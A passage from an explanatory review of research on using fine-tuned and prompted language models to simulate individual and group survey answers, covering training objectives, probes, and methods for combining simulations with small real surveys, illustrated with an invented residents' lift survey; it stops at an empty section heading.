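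Li and colleagues tested this on four Pew Research Center surveys and the General Social Survey, using the 200 people in each who had answered the most questions. The prompt included a profile based on some of the person's answers. They trained on most of the remaining answers and kept a tenth for testing. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, except in the last column, where GPT-5 received the profile and the person's five most relevant answers.

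| Survey | One shared LoRA | Separate LoRA for each person | Aplaud+ | GPT-5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 65.2% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 63.8% |
| Trust in science | 72.1% | 77.0% | 79.4% | 70.0% |
| Family and relationships | 59.8% | 63.0% | 65.2% | 61.7% |
| Economic inequality | 47.0% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 52.1% |
| General Social Survey | 50.3% | 50.4% | 51.4% | 51.1% |

Aplaud+ beat the shared LoRA by 1.1 to 7.3 points. The paper reports neither a modal baseline nor retest agreement, so it's hard to tell how much of the possible improvement this represents. It also doesn't report whether the model had seen other people's answers to the test questions. The researchers probably split each person's answers into training and test sets separately, in which case the model had seen them.

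New people can apparently be added after the shared part is trained. When Li and colleagues trained that part on people outside the test, using Llama-2-7B, accuracy stayed within a point of the original on four surveys and fell by about three points on the fifth. But each person still has to answer enough questions. On the two surveys where the researchers reduced the personal data, adapters trained on a tenth of each person's training answers were two to three points worse than the shared LoRA, and those trained on a fifth were about equal to it.

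The researchers say people had 20 to 40 answers each, so the ten reference answers in the residents' study would be roughly a quarter to a half as many. Personal adapters trained on a fifth to a half of the data gained at most 2.4 points, so they would probably help the residents' simulations only slightly unless each resident answered more questions.

### New questions and new topics

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on some of the nine domains and tested it on the others. After training on one domain, it scored 49.5% on the other eight and had its largest lead over the best prompted model, 4.3 points. After training on eight, it scored 62.8% on the ninth, slightly below Qwen2.5-72B's 64.1%. The model evidently didn't need many training topics to gain an advantage. That would make sense if it was mainly learning how residents tend to answer rather than what they think about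 each issue.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, found much clearer transfer to new topics, but for groups rather than individuals. They collected 3,229 questions from Pew surveys and the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners or Republicans. They trained the model to predict the share of each group that chose each option. If 45% of Southerners chose an answer, the model learned to give it a probability of 45%.

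The table shows how far the predicted shares were from the real ones for two of the four fine-tuned models. The measure counts a shift to a distant point on the scale as a larger error than a shift to the next one. The GSS column uses the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

| Method | New Pew topics | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 0.173 | 0.206 |
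| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A fresh sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Across the four models, fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32–40% on new topics and 39–42% on the other survey. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 46% for new topics, which doesn't match its results table.) After training, the 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate than a prompted model ten times its size.

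Fine-tuning also improved predictions for groups that weren't in the training data. None of the 22 training groups was defined by age, yet fine-tuning closed about 45% of the gap between Llama-2-7B's prompted predictions and real respondents' answers for age groups, nearly the same as the 47% for groups in the training data. This can be reconciled with what Orlikowski and colleagues found, because they predicted individuals' ratings rather than a group's answers. Averaging over hundreds of people cancels out most individual differences, so even a small difference between young and old becomes visible. The same difference rarely changes a model's best guess of one person's rating.

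More data would help, though with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training data gave about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce the distance for one of their models, Mistral-7B, from 0.096 to about 0.07.

Better predictions for groups would still do little for individuals, as the 62.2% that Park and colleagues got from fine-tuning with demographics suggests.

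Predicting individuals' answers is hardest in a new study on a new subject. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the *Twin-2K-500* answers, then had it predict the same people's answers to new questions, covering 164 outcomes in the team's 19 new studies. The fine-tuned version didn't beat the best prompted one, ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, whose answers had a correlation of only 0.23 with people's own.

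Peng and colleagues also tried building digital twins with Centaur, a 2025 model meant to predict human behaviour in general. Other researchers made it by fine-tuning Llama on Psych-101, the collection of psychology experiments that Ziems and colleagues also used. Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1, but the Llama model underneath may simply be weaker, so this doesn't show that the fine-tuning was useless. Peng and colleagues also suggest that their prompt format may not have suited Centaur, and that their studies may have been too different from its training data. Comparing Centaur with the original Llama model on the same 19 studies would separate these explanations.

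### The gains side by side

| New at test | Study | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| People | Park and colleagues, interviews and survey answers | From 69.0% to 75.2% |
| People | Chen and colleagues, 10 to 50 residents in training | From 2.2 points below the best prompted model to 5.8 above |
| People | Orlikowski and colleagues, demographics | Almost no gain over the text alone |
| Some of a person's answers | Li and colleagues, personal adapters | 1.1 to 7.3 points above a shared LoRA |
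| Questions | Chen and colleagues, main test | 1.9 points above the best prompted model |
| Topics | Chen and colleagues, one to eight domains in training | From 1.3 points below the best prompted model to 4.3 above |
| Topics, for groups | Suh and colleagues | Distance from real answers reduced by 32–40% |
| Whole studies | Peng and colleagues | No better than the best prompted model |

The studies differ in too many ways to rank exactly. For example, Park and colleagues used more than 200 times as many training answers as Chen and colleagues, so familiar questions may not be the only reason Park and colleagues saw a larger gain.

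Still, a local authority that wants to predict individual residents' answers would probably do best to ask some of them the actual question first. It could survey 40 households about a lift scheme, fine-tune a model on their answers, and predict the remaining households' answers from what it already knows about them. Chen and colleagues could test this by training on 40 residents' answers to all 50 questions and predicting the other 20 residents' answers. But every new proposal would need its own small survey, which is part of the work that simulation was supposed to save.

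## Is next-token prediction itself the obstacle?

Chen and colleagues got only a small gain in accuracy from fine-tuning, and they suspect that further progress will need methods beyond next-token prediction. The objective is not an obstacle in principle, because a model minimizes its loss by giving each answer its true probability, but training can fall well short of that. Several 2026 studies tried other objectives and got modest improvements, mostly by making better use of information the model already had.

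### What the loss rewards

Suppose a large number of residents are indistinguishable on paper, with the same life history and the same earlier answers. A share q₁ of them choose the first option, q₂ the second, and so on, while the model gives these options the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The average penalty is then:

average loss = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + …) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) measures how unpredictable the residents' answers are given the prompt, and it doesn't depend on the model. KL(q‖p), the KL divergence between the real shares and the model's probabilities, is never negative and is zero only when the two match exactly. Lowering the loss therefore means moving the model's probabilities towards the real shares.

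Say that 55% of these residents want the upper floors to pay more for a lift and 45% want everyone to pay equally. The best any method can do is to predict "upper floors" every time, which is right for 55% of them. The lowest possible average loss, using natural logarithms, is:

−(0.55 × ln 0.55 + 0.45 × ln 0.45) = 0.688 nats

A model that gives each option 50% has a loss of 0.693. One that gives "upper floors" 90% has a higher loss, 1.094, but is as accurate as a perfect model because it picks the same option.

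A different training objective wouldn't raise accuracy above 55%. If the model earned one point for each correct answer, it would learn to answer "upper floors" every time, which is right for 55% of residents. A model that first inferred each resident's beliefs would do no better, because it would have to infer them from identical prompts.

More information can raise the limit. Suppose the researcher also asks how residents split their last repair bill, and the answers divide them into two equal groups. In one group 90% want the upper floors to pay more, and in the other 20% do. The overall split is still 55 to 45, but the best accuracy is now 85%, because predicting each group's majority view is right for 90% of the first group and 80% of the second. The lowest possible loss falls to 0.413.

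A simulation of these residents can therefore lose accuracy in three ways:

| Situation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The prompt includes the repair bill, and the model uses it perfectly | 85% |
| Missing information: the prompt leaves out the repair bill | 55% |
| Imperfect learning: the model also gets the split backwards and picks "pay equally" | 45% |
| Output choice: the model has the right 55–45 split but picks an option at random in those proportions | 50.5% |

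Only imperfect learning is a failure of training. In the residents' study, how the answer is chosen does not lower the fine-tuned model's exact-match score, because the software always picks the option with the highest probability.

### What ordinary text teaches

The argument from the loss assumes plenty of suitable data, and ordinary text is a poor source of it. People rarely write down their life story together with their private answers to a questionnaire. A model has to infer how the two are related from memoirs, arguments, news reports and published surveys, so its probabilities may reflect what people write more than what residents would tell an interviewer. This fits the earlier finding that training on ten questions taught the model a good deal about how residents answer the other forty.

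Even if suitable documents were common, the answers would make up very little of the loss. A 6,500-word interview is roughly 8,700 tokens, and an answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token. In the example above, learning to use the repair bill lowers the loss on that token by 0.275 nats, or about 0.00003 nats per token averaged over the whole document. Slightly better predictions of the speaker's grammar and phrasing would lower the loss far more.

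Something similar can happen in fine-tuning when the target is a long piece of text. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate people's comments, reviews and emails. Another language model judged how well the simulated responses matched the substance of the real ones. Imitation training lowered the average score from 9.5 to 6.5 on what appears to be a 100-point scale. In one example, the model learned a user's fondness for emojis but missed the main points of their response. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the loss only to the answer.

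Post-training can then move a model further from the true probabilities. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that much of the reported failure of simulation comes from asking post-trained assistants to play people. In Kang's tests on conversations, base models predicted people's responses more accurately than post-trained models did and produced more varied responses.

But post-training can't be the only problem. *SimBench* found that post-training improved predictions of survey answers overall, even though it narrowed their spread. And Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that the base model Mistral-7B barely distinguished between demographic groups. Replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt shifted its predictions by less than 2% of their average error, compared with 3.9% for a post-trained version of the model.

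### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model may also contain better information than its answers show. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026), in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, tested this by training probes on models' hidden states to predict how 22 demographic groups answered survey questions. The probes' predictions matched the real answer distributions 52–66% better than the models' next-token probabilities did. The probes were competitive with fine-tuning and took nearly 300 times less computation.

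The information appeared quickly in the middle layers. Jahanparast and colleagues traced the gap to the unembedding, the final table of weights that turns a hidden state into a score for each possible token. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, training only this table produced 75–78% of the improvement from full fine-tuning with LoRA.

This is evidence against blaming next-token training as a whole, since that training produced the hidden states. It also gives some support to Chen and colleagues' suspicion, because the model loses the information when it produces next-token probabilities.

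The result is about groups, however, and a probe can improve on a model's answers without containing much information about who is answering. Because the probe learns from real survey answers, it may pick up general patterns in how people respond. Robbani also found that a probe came 21–31% closer to the survey results than Mistral-7B's answers did, but averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question came much closer still. For groups defined by age and party, the average distance from the real answers was 0.300 for the model, 0.211 for the probe and 0.133 for the other groups' average.

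Robbani then checked whether the probe could rank the groups correctly on each question. Its rankings barely correlated with the real ones (−0.05 to 0.07), and the model's own answers did slightly better (0.06 to 0.11). The probe apparently estimated how people in general answer a question better than the model did, but it was no better at telling groups apart. Jahanparast and colleagues tested their probes on questions left out of training, so memorised averages can't explain their result in the same way, but it is still unclear how much of their 52–66% comes from differences between groups.

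Gaps like this also appear on ordinary tests with correct answers, where *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes can beat a model's own answers. One possible cause is a bias toward one answer. If a model gives "true" a probability of 80% for true statements and 60% for false ones, it will call every statement true, even though a cutoff of 70% would separate the two perfectly.

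*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a case of this kind. A small model judged statements with 50.0% accuracy, while an internal probe reached 89.8%. Much of the information missing from the model's answers was in its output probabilities. In two larger models, ranking the statements by the models' output probabilities worked almost as well as the probe. A researcher could fix such an error by adjusting the output, without a new training objective.

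### Keeping the probabilities

Reporting only the most likely option is the best choice for exact match, but it misrepresents the population, as in the invented lift survey. Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured this distortion by asking models either for one answer or for a percentage for each option. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was between 0.056 and 0.090 for single answers and between 0.011 and 0.023 for percentages. But even when the researchers scored the full probabilities, the models did worse than simple baselines at predicting individuals' answers, so discarding probabilities wasn't the main problem in predicting individuals.

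The way a researcher obtains the probabilities also seems to matter little. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses the accuracy of a model's estimates as the number of real respondents they are worth. For Qwen3.5-9B, next-token probabilities were worth 7.0 respondents and stated percentages 5.7. The errors of the two methods had a correlation of 0.84, so both mostly reflect the same mistakes in what the model has learned. Averaging Claude Fable 5.2's answers as sixteen different people was worth 22.0 respondents, compared with 23.2 for asking it directly.

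### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning scores a model's complete responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a separate model for each of 21 American voters, 18 Swiss election candidates and six German parties. Each model wrote a short argument and then an answer, and earned most of its reward for matching the real answer. The prompt didn't describe the person or party, so the model learned about them only from training on their answers.

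Reinforcement learning was compared with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example arguments and answers. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised the F1 score, averaged over the answer options on a scale from 0 to 100, by 1.4 to 6.5 points in eight of nine combinations of model and data set. But reinforcement learning alone did worse than fine-tuning in eight of the nine.

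The added training used the same people's answers, so it made better use of existing information. The improvement is fairly uncertain because each American had only 12 test questions. The best score for American voters was 45.4, compared with 33.3 for random answers.

Unlike the next-token loss, a reward for exact matches pushes the model to give the most likely answer every time. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* by adding a second reward based on how groups answer. Suppose 55% of real Republicans choose an option but only 40% of simulated ones do. A simulated Republican who chooses it then earns an extra 0.15, the difference between the two shares. If more than 55% of simulated Republicans choose it, the reward becomes a penalty.

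They trained Qwen3-4B on American survey answers, with each person's demographics in the prompt. The last column of the table shows results for new questions, and the other columns show results for new people answering questions from the training data. "Distance" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and real group answers. "Group differences" is the correlation between real and simulated groups' departures from the overall pattern.

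| Method | Accuracy | Distance | Group differences | Accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from everyone's answers | 46.4% | 0.007 | 0.00 | 51.3% |
| Prompting | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.22 | 51.5% |
| Training to match distributions | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.08 | 45.9% |
| Reward for exact matches | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.30 | 53.5% |
| Both rewards | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.33 | 53.1% |

Adding the group reward brought the simulated population closer to the real one with almost no loss of accuracy. The target shares came from the training respondents' answers, so this too mainly made better use of existing data.

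Training to match distributions gave an almost perfect overall fit but captured few of the differences between groups. Its accuracy was low partly because Ma and colleagues drew every method's answers at random from that method's probabilities. Training to match distributions adjusts the next-token probabilities of the answer options, so it isn't really an alternative to next-token prediction. Ordinary next-token training on individual answers has the same ideal solution, because averaging the penalty over a group's members gives the formula at the start of this section.

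None of these scores shows that the model predicts individuals well. Ma and colleagues don't report a baseline that always gives the most common answer, but random draws from everyone's answers were right 46.4% of the time. By the same reasoning that set limits on retest agreement, that baseline would score between 46.4% and about 68%. Even the best trained model, at 52.4%, may not beat it.

### Modelling beliefs

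*HumanLM* provides the best evidence for Chen and colleagues' view. Wu and colleagues trained a model to describe the state of mind behind a response as well as to reproduce the response itself. The descriptions covered beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and manner of communicating. For a comment on a wildfire, for example, the model might write "empathy towards victims". A second language model scored how well each description matched the person's real comment, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring descriptions more likely. When simulating a new response, the model reasoned about these states before writing.

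This raised the average score to 13.2, compared with 10.4 for the best alternative, which used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the response. In a separate test, 111 people wrote a response to a Reddit post and then compared it with simulated ones. They rated 55.9% of *HumanLM*'s responses as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative. The methods used the same data about each user, so the improvement came from using that data better.

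This result may not carry over to questionnaires. A model can imitate the style of a written comment at the expense of its substance, but an option number has no style to imitate. Wu and colleagues also used language models to produce both the training scores and the main test scores, although they used different models for each. The human ratings are better evidence, and they show a smaller relative gain.

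Researchers can also add a model of beliefs through prompting alone. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with three calls to a language model. The first turns a profile into a personality summary, with scores for traits such as sensitivity to fairness. The second infers from the summary how the person would react to a particular situation, and the third uses that reaction to choose an answer.

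Across four language models, this method matched the results of two sets of classic psychology experiments better than simpler prompts did. It can only lose information about the person, because the later calls don't include the original profile, so any benefit must come from helping the model use what remains. Deng and colleagues scored only group results, so it's unclear whether the method would identify which resident opposes a lift.

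### Learning from what people do

Records of behaviour can add information, either about people in general or about one person. *OdysSim* (2026) used the first kind to continue training a base model, which made the model considerably better at predicting how people respond. The records came from a large collection of human behaviour. *OdysSim* chose a base model over a post-trained one because it considered post-trained models too agreeable and too alike.

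This training didn't noticeably help the models answer surveys as particular groups would. Robbani tested the *OdysSim* models before and after about ten billion tokens of it, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.03. Learning more about how people behave in general apparently did little to help the models distinguish one group from another.

Records of one person's behaviour are more promising for that purpose, as the privacy study by Fawaz and colleagues suggested. The residents' records might show whether they paid towards past repairs or attended meetings about parking. A model could use such records with ordinary next-token prediction, because adding them changes the prompt rather than the training objective.

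### How strong is the case for a new objective?

Chen and colleagues' claim is most convincing when data are limited. No community can supply endless examples, and a new proposal has no past answers. With a few hundred training answers, many models fit the data about equally well, and the objective influences which of them training produces. Results from Berdoz and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues show that changing the objective can help when the data stay the same. A model that learned what each resident considers fair might also predict their answers about an unfamiliar cost-sharing scheme better than one that learned only their past choices.

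The claim that next-token prediction imposes a fundamental limit is much weaker. The new objectives have raised scores by a few points, and all of these methods start from models trained on next-token prediction. The American fine-tuning results also count against the claim, because next-token training on rich prompts closed 79% of the gap between the modal baseline and people's own consistency. The residents' model had far less to learn from, so its 51.6% is weak evidence of what the objective could achieve.

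A direct test would be to train the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same residents' answers twice, once with the next-token loss and once with a reward for correct answers or inferred beliefs. A third version would keep the next-token loss but add ten more of each resident's answers to the prompt. If the third version improved most on unseen questions, missing information would be the larger obstacle. If changing the objective helped more, that would be evidence that the objective is the larger obstacle, which Chen and colleagues' benchmark can't provide.

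## What can simulated respondents be used for?

Simulated respondents can make a small survey somewhat more precise and help researchers choose which questions to ask, but they are poor substitutes for a survey. They often misjudge individuals, and many of these errors go in the same direction, so they do not cancel out when researchers estimate what a group thinks.

### Why the errors don't cancel out

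In the invented lift survey, the simulation was wrong about 40 of the 100 residents. Its total for each option would still have been correct if these errors had cancelled out, but it picked "upper floors pay more" for 60 residents when only 45 had chosen it, so its estimate was 15 points too high.

Suppose every simulated answer contains a shared error b, which is the same for everyone, and a random error with variance σ² that differs from person to person. For n simulated people:

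average squared error of the group's average = b² + σ²/n

Simulating more people reduces only the second term. If b is 8 percentage points and σ is 50, the typical error is 9.4 points with 100 simulated people and 8.0 with 10,000, and adding more people cannot bring it below 8.

When Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) simulated American survey answers in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, going from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Simulated people are likely to share errors when one model generates all their answers. For example, the digital twins that Peng and colleagues built were more favourable to technology as a group than the people they represented.

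### Eight distortions in the American simulations

The table gives Park and colleagues' results for each of their eight distortions, comparing Claude Opus 5.5's simulations based on demographics with those based on interviews and survey answers.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | Real participants | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a question's average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
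| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance from the real distribution, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Variation that a single dimension can explain | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
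| Lean towards the choice that earns the most in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

Richer information roughly halved every distortion except the last, but it didn't eliminate any of them. The simulated population was still less divided than the real one, and its opinions were still too easy to predict from one another. A researcher using it to study how attitudes fit together would overestimate how strongly they are related.

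The exaggerated experimental effects could lead researchers to recruit too few participants, because they often estimate an effect's size in advance to decide how many people they need. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with the customary 80% probability takes about 400 people in each group. If a simulation makes the effect look 4.9 times as large, the same calculation gives 17 people per group, and the real experiment would probably miss the effect.

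The simulations were much better at ranking the effects. Across the five experiments, the sizes of the simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92. This could help a researcher decide which experiments to run first, although five experiments is a very small sample to generalise from. In the one experiment where people showed no statistically significant effect, simulations based on demographics produced a significant positive effect, and simulations based on survey answers produced a significant negative one. Simulations that included the interview correctly showed no significant effect.

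### Replacing a poll

Researchers at the Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of its surveys of the American public. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that these synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), they add that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. The last error would be serious for a residents' committee because it hides minority views.

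Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion in its own surveys, according to *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026).

The accuracy of a simulated poll depends greatly on the question. Morris and colleagues took the demographics of 1,000 Americans from census data, added political attitudes estimated from about 15,000 survey respondents, and had GPT-5.4 give the probability of each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 points. They attribute more than half of this error to the estimated attitudes and the rest to the language model.

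The simulated poll was off by 2.1 points on approval of President Trump, about as close as another real poll of 1,000 people would come, but by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela. In an earlier test with an older model, GPT-4o-mini, Morris and colleagues asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built. The simulation put the wrong answer in the lead and produced almost no "don't know" responses. Zoning is closer than presidential approval to the decisions a residents' committee faces, and models' training data includes far fewer polls about it.

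Forecasting an election is a fairer test, because the results can't be in the model's training data. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the survey company Verasight simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive races. It adjusted these samples to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on party identification, then used GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each simulated voter would vote. It finalized its forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

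| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. Subtracting each method's average lean reduces it to 6.0 points for the simulations and 5.1 for the polls, so about half of the polls' advantage came from their smaller average lean. The comparison covers only 14 races, with a difference of one winner, so it is modest evidence that the polls were better. Verasight sells surveys of real people, but it had little room to influence the result because the forecasts were fixed in advance.

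Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups, while Verasight's got the direction of most differences right but made them too small. The way the researchers obtained the answers may partly explain the discrepancy. Verasight averaged each simulated voter's probabilities, and probabilities close to even make groups look more alike. Picking the most likely answer for every person makes groups look more different, because a group that leans 60 to 40 can come out as unanimous.

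### How many real people is a simulation worth?

An average error in points doesn't tell a researcher how many interviews a simulation could save. The measure from *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, which expresses accuracy as a number of real respondents, does. A simulation's worth is:

r = V / G

A simulation is worth V/G respondents, where V is the average variance of a single person's answer and G is the simulation's average squared error. On 961 questions from seven survey programmes, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the best. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a poll of 23 people typically misses the true figure by about 10 percentage points.

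The models did better on 250 questions from polls conducted after their training, where they were worth 7 to 49 respondents. Those polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model was more accurate. On surveys of African, Latin American and other populations with less presence online, even Claude Fable 5.2 was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

On the General Social Survey, the model's simulated answers were as informative as those of 345 real respondents, probably because its training data included some of the published results. Memorized totals could help a model match the most common American answers in studies that use this survey, such as Park and colleagues', but wouldn't help it tell one participant from another.

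These are averages, and the errors are very uneven. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of Claude Fable 5.2's squared error, and a researcher with a new question can't know whether it belongs to that tenth.

Checking one model against another doesn't solve this. When Claude Fable 5.2 was off by more than five points, the second-best model was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Because models share errors, combining them also adds little. If two equally accurate models have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the number of respondents each is worth by 2 / (1 + ρ), which is only 1.11 when ρ is 0.8. Together, the sixteen models were worth 25 respondents, compared with the 207 they would have been worth if their errors had been unrelated.

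Giving a model real poll results helps much more than combining it with other models. On questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents on its own and 33 when combined with twelve other models. With the real results of ten other questions from the same poll in its prompt, it was worth 45.

The largest gains were in estimates for groups. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of all residents and 72% of older residents support a lift, but a survey finds that only 45% of all residents do. The model has probably overestimated support among older residents too. Adding its predicted 12-point difference to the survey's 45% gives a better estimate, 57%. For groups in the weekly poll, this adjustment made Claude Fable 5.2's estimates worth as much as surveying 116 members of the group, up from 27. Putting the overall survey result in the prompt raised that number to 163.

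### Combining a simulation with a small survey

The simplest way to combine a survey of n people with a simulation is to count the simulation as w extra respondents:

estimate = (n × survey result + w × simulated result) / (n + w)

The best w is r, the simulation's worth, which makes the combined estimate worth n + r respondents. If 45% of 40 surveyed residents support a lift, and a simulation worth 20 respondents predicts 60%, the estimate is (40 × 45 + 20 × 60) / 60, or 50%. On average over many such questions, this is as accurate as surveying 60 people.

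But the committee has to know how many real respondents the simulation is worth on questions like this one. If the committee counts the simulation as 20 respondents when it is worth only 5, the combined estimate is as accurate as a survey of 30 people, which is worse than using the 40 real answers alone. Nobody has measured how many respondents any model is worth on questions about lifts and parking in a Chinese neighbourhood.

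Another method, prediction-powered inference, avoids this problem by using the survey to measure the simulation's error. It needs a prediction for every person in the population, including those in the survey:

estimate = survey result + λ × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction for the people surveyed)

The weight λ sets how much the estimate uses the simulation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Say a committee surveys 100 of 1,000 households at random, and 45% of those surveyed support the lift. The simulation predicts 60% support across all the households and 58% among the 100 surveyed. With λ at 1, the estimate is 45 + (60 − 58), or 47%.

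The simulation overestimated support among the surveyed households by 13 points, but this did no harm because subtracting one simulated average from the other cancels any error that is the same for everyone. The simulation contributed only the difference between the two averages, which suggested that the surveyed households were slightly less favourable than the rest. A model that gives everyone the same answer contributes nothing, because the two averages are then equal.

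The benefit therefore depends on how well the model tells people apart. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give an approximate formula for the number of respondents that the combined estimate is worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 − R²)

If the predictions explain 10% of the variation in people's answers (an R² of 0.10), combining them with 100 interviews gives about as much precision as 111 interviews alone. If they explain 40%, the equivalent is about 167 interviews. The Columbia digital twins explained only about 4%, so they would add the equivalent of about four interviews to every 100.

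Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, with census data on many more people. Conventional statistical models increased the effective sample size for estimating averages by about 7 to 12%, and language models increased it by less.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found similarly small gains on three questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, its four ways of simulating answers missed the true average by 35% to 86%. (The abstract gives the lower figure as 24%, but that comes from a baseline that uses no language model.) Correcting the simulations with 100 real answers reduced the average error to between 3% and 5%.

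Most of that improvement must have come from the real answers. The method chose λ automatically, and λ averaged only 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the estimates stayed close to the survey results. The simulations increased the effective sample size by 1 to 7% on average, and by 14% in the best case. With λ fixed at 1, the simulations reduced it by about a third or more. These models were small or fairly old, and better ones might get a larger weight.

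Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 real answers between fine-tuning a model and correcting its estimates. The error was lowest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. The two sets must be separate, because a model's errors on its own training answers are unusually small. Fine-tuning on most of the answers makes more sense when the aim is to predict each remaining household's answers.

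A correction for the whole population can worsen estimates for a group within it. In the diet survey, the correction reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

### Choosing questions for a questionnaire

A researcher who is still designing a survey may only need to know which draft questions nearly everyone would answer the same way, or which would reveal differences between groups. Exact percentages aren't necessary at that stage. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested whether simulations can help identify such questions, using an annual survey of residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county.

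Researchers had GPT-4.1 simulate the 1,271 people who took the 2025 survey, giving it each person's demographics and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey. They registered its predictions before the 2026 survey began and later compared them with the answers of 1,161 residents.

The predictions were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about zero if they are unrelated. The last column shows how closely two random halves of the real respondents agreed with each other.

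| Ranking of the 22 questions by | Simulation and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variation in answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

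The simulation ranked questions fairly well by their average answer and by most group differences. It did poorly on differences by ideology, but conservatives and liberals differed so little on these mostly local questions that even the two halves of the real sample barely agreed on how the questions ranked. Its weaker performance in predicting how much answers vary is more of a problem, because finding questions on which people disagree is one of the main purposes of pre-testing. Fine-tuning on an earlier survey raised the correlation between simulated and real variation to about 0.44.

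The simulated percentages were often far off, and the distribution of answers differed significantly from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions. In the simulation, 85% of people walked a few times a week, compared with 16% in reality. The simulation also predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but 56% of real residents said they knew nothing about it. A model seems to have trouble leaving out what it learned about a city in training when it simulates someone who lacks that knowledge.

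Bafna and colleagues suggest using simulations to narrow down a list of draft questions before testing the best ones on people. This is a sensible use, since a mistake would make the researcher lose a good question rather than report a false finding. But they didn't test whether researchers who follow the simulated rankings end up with better questionnaires, or whether simulations can detect questions that people misunderstand. With only 22 questions, the true correlation for average answers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.90.

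### Trying out a policy on simulated neighbours

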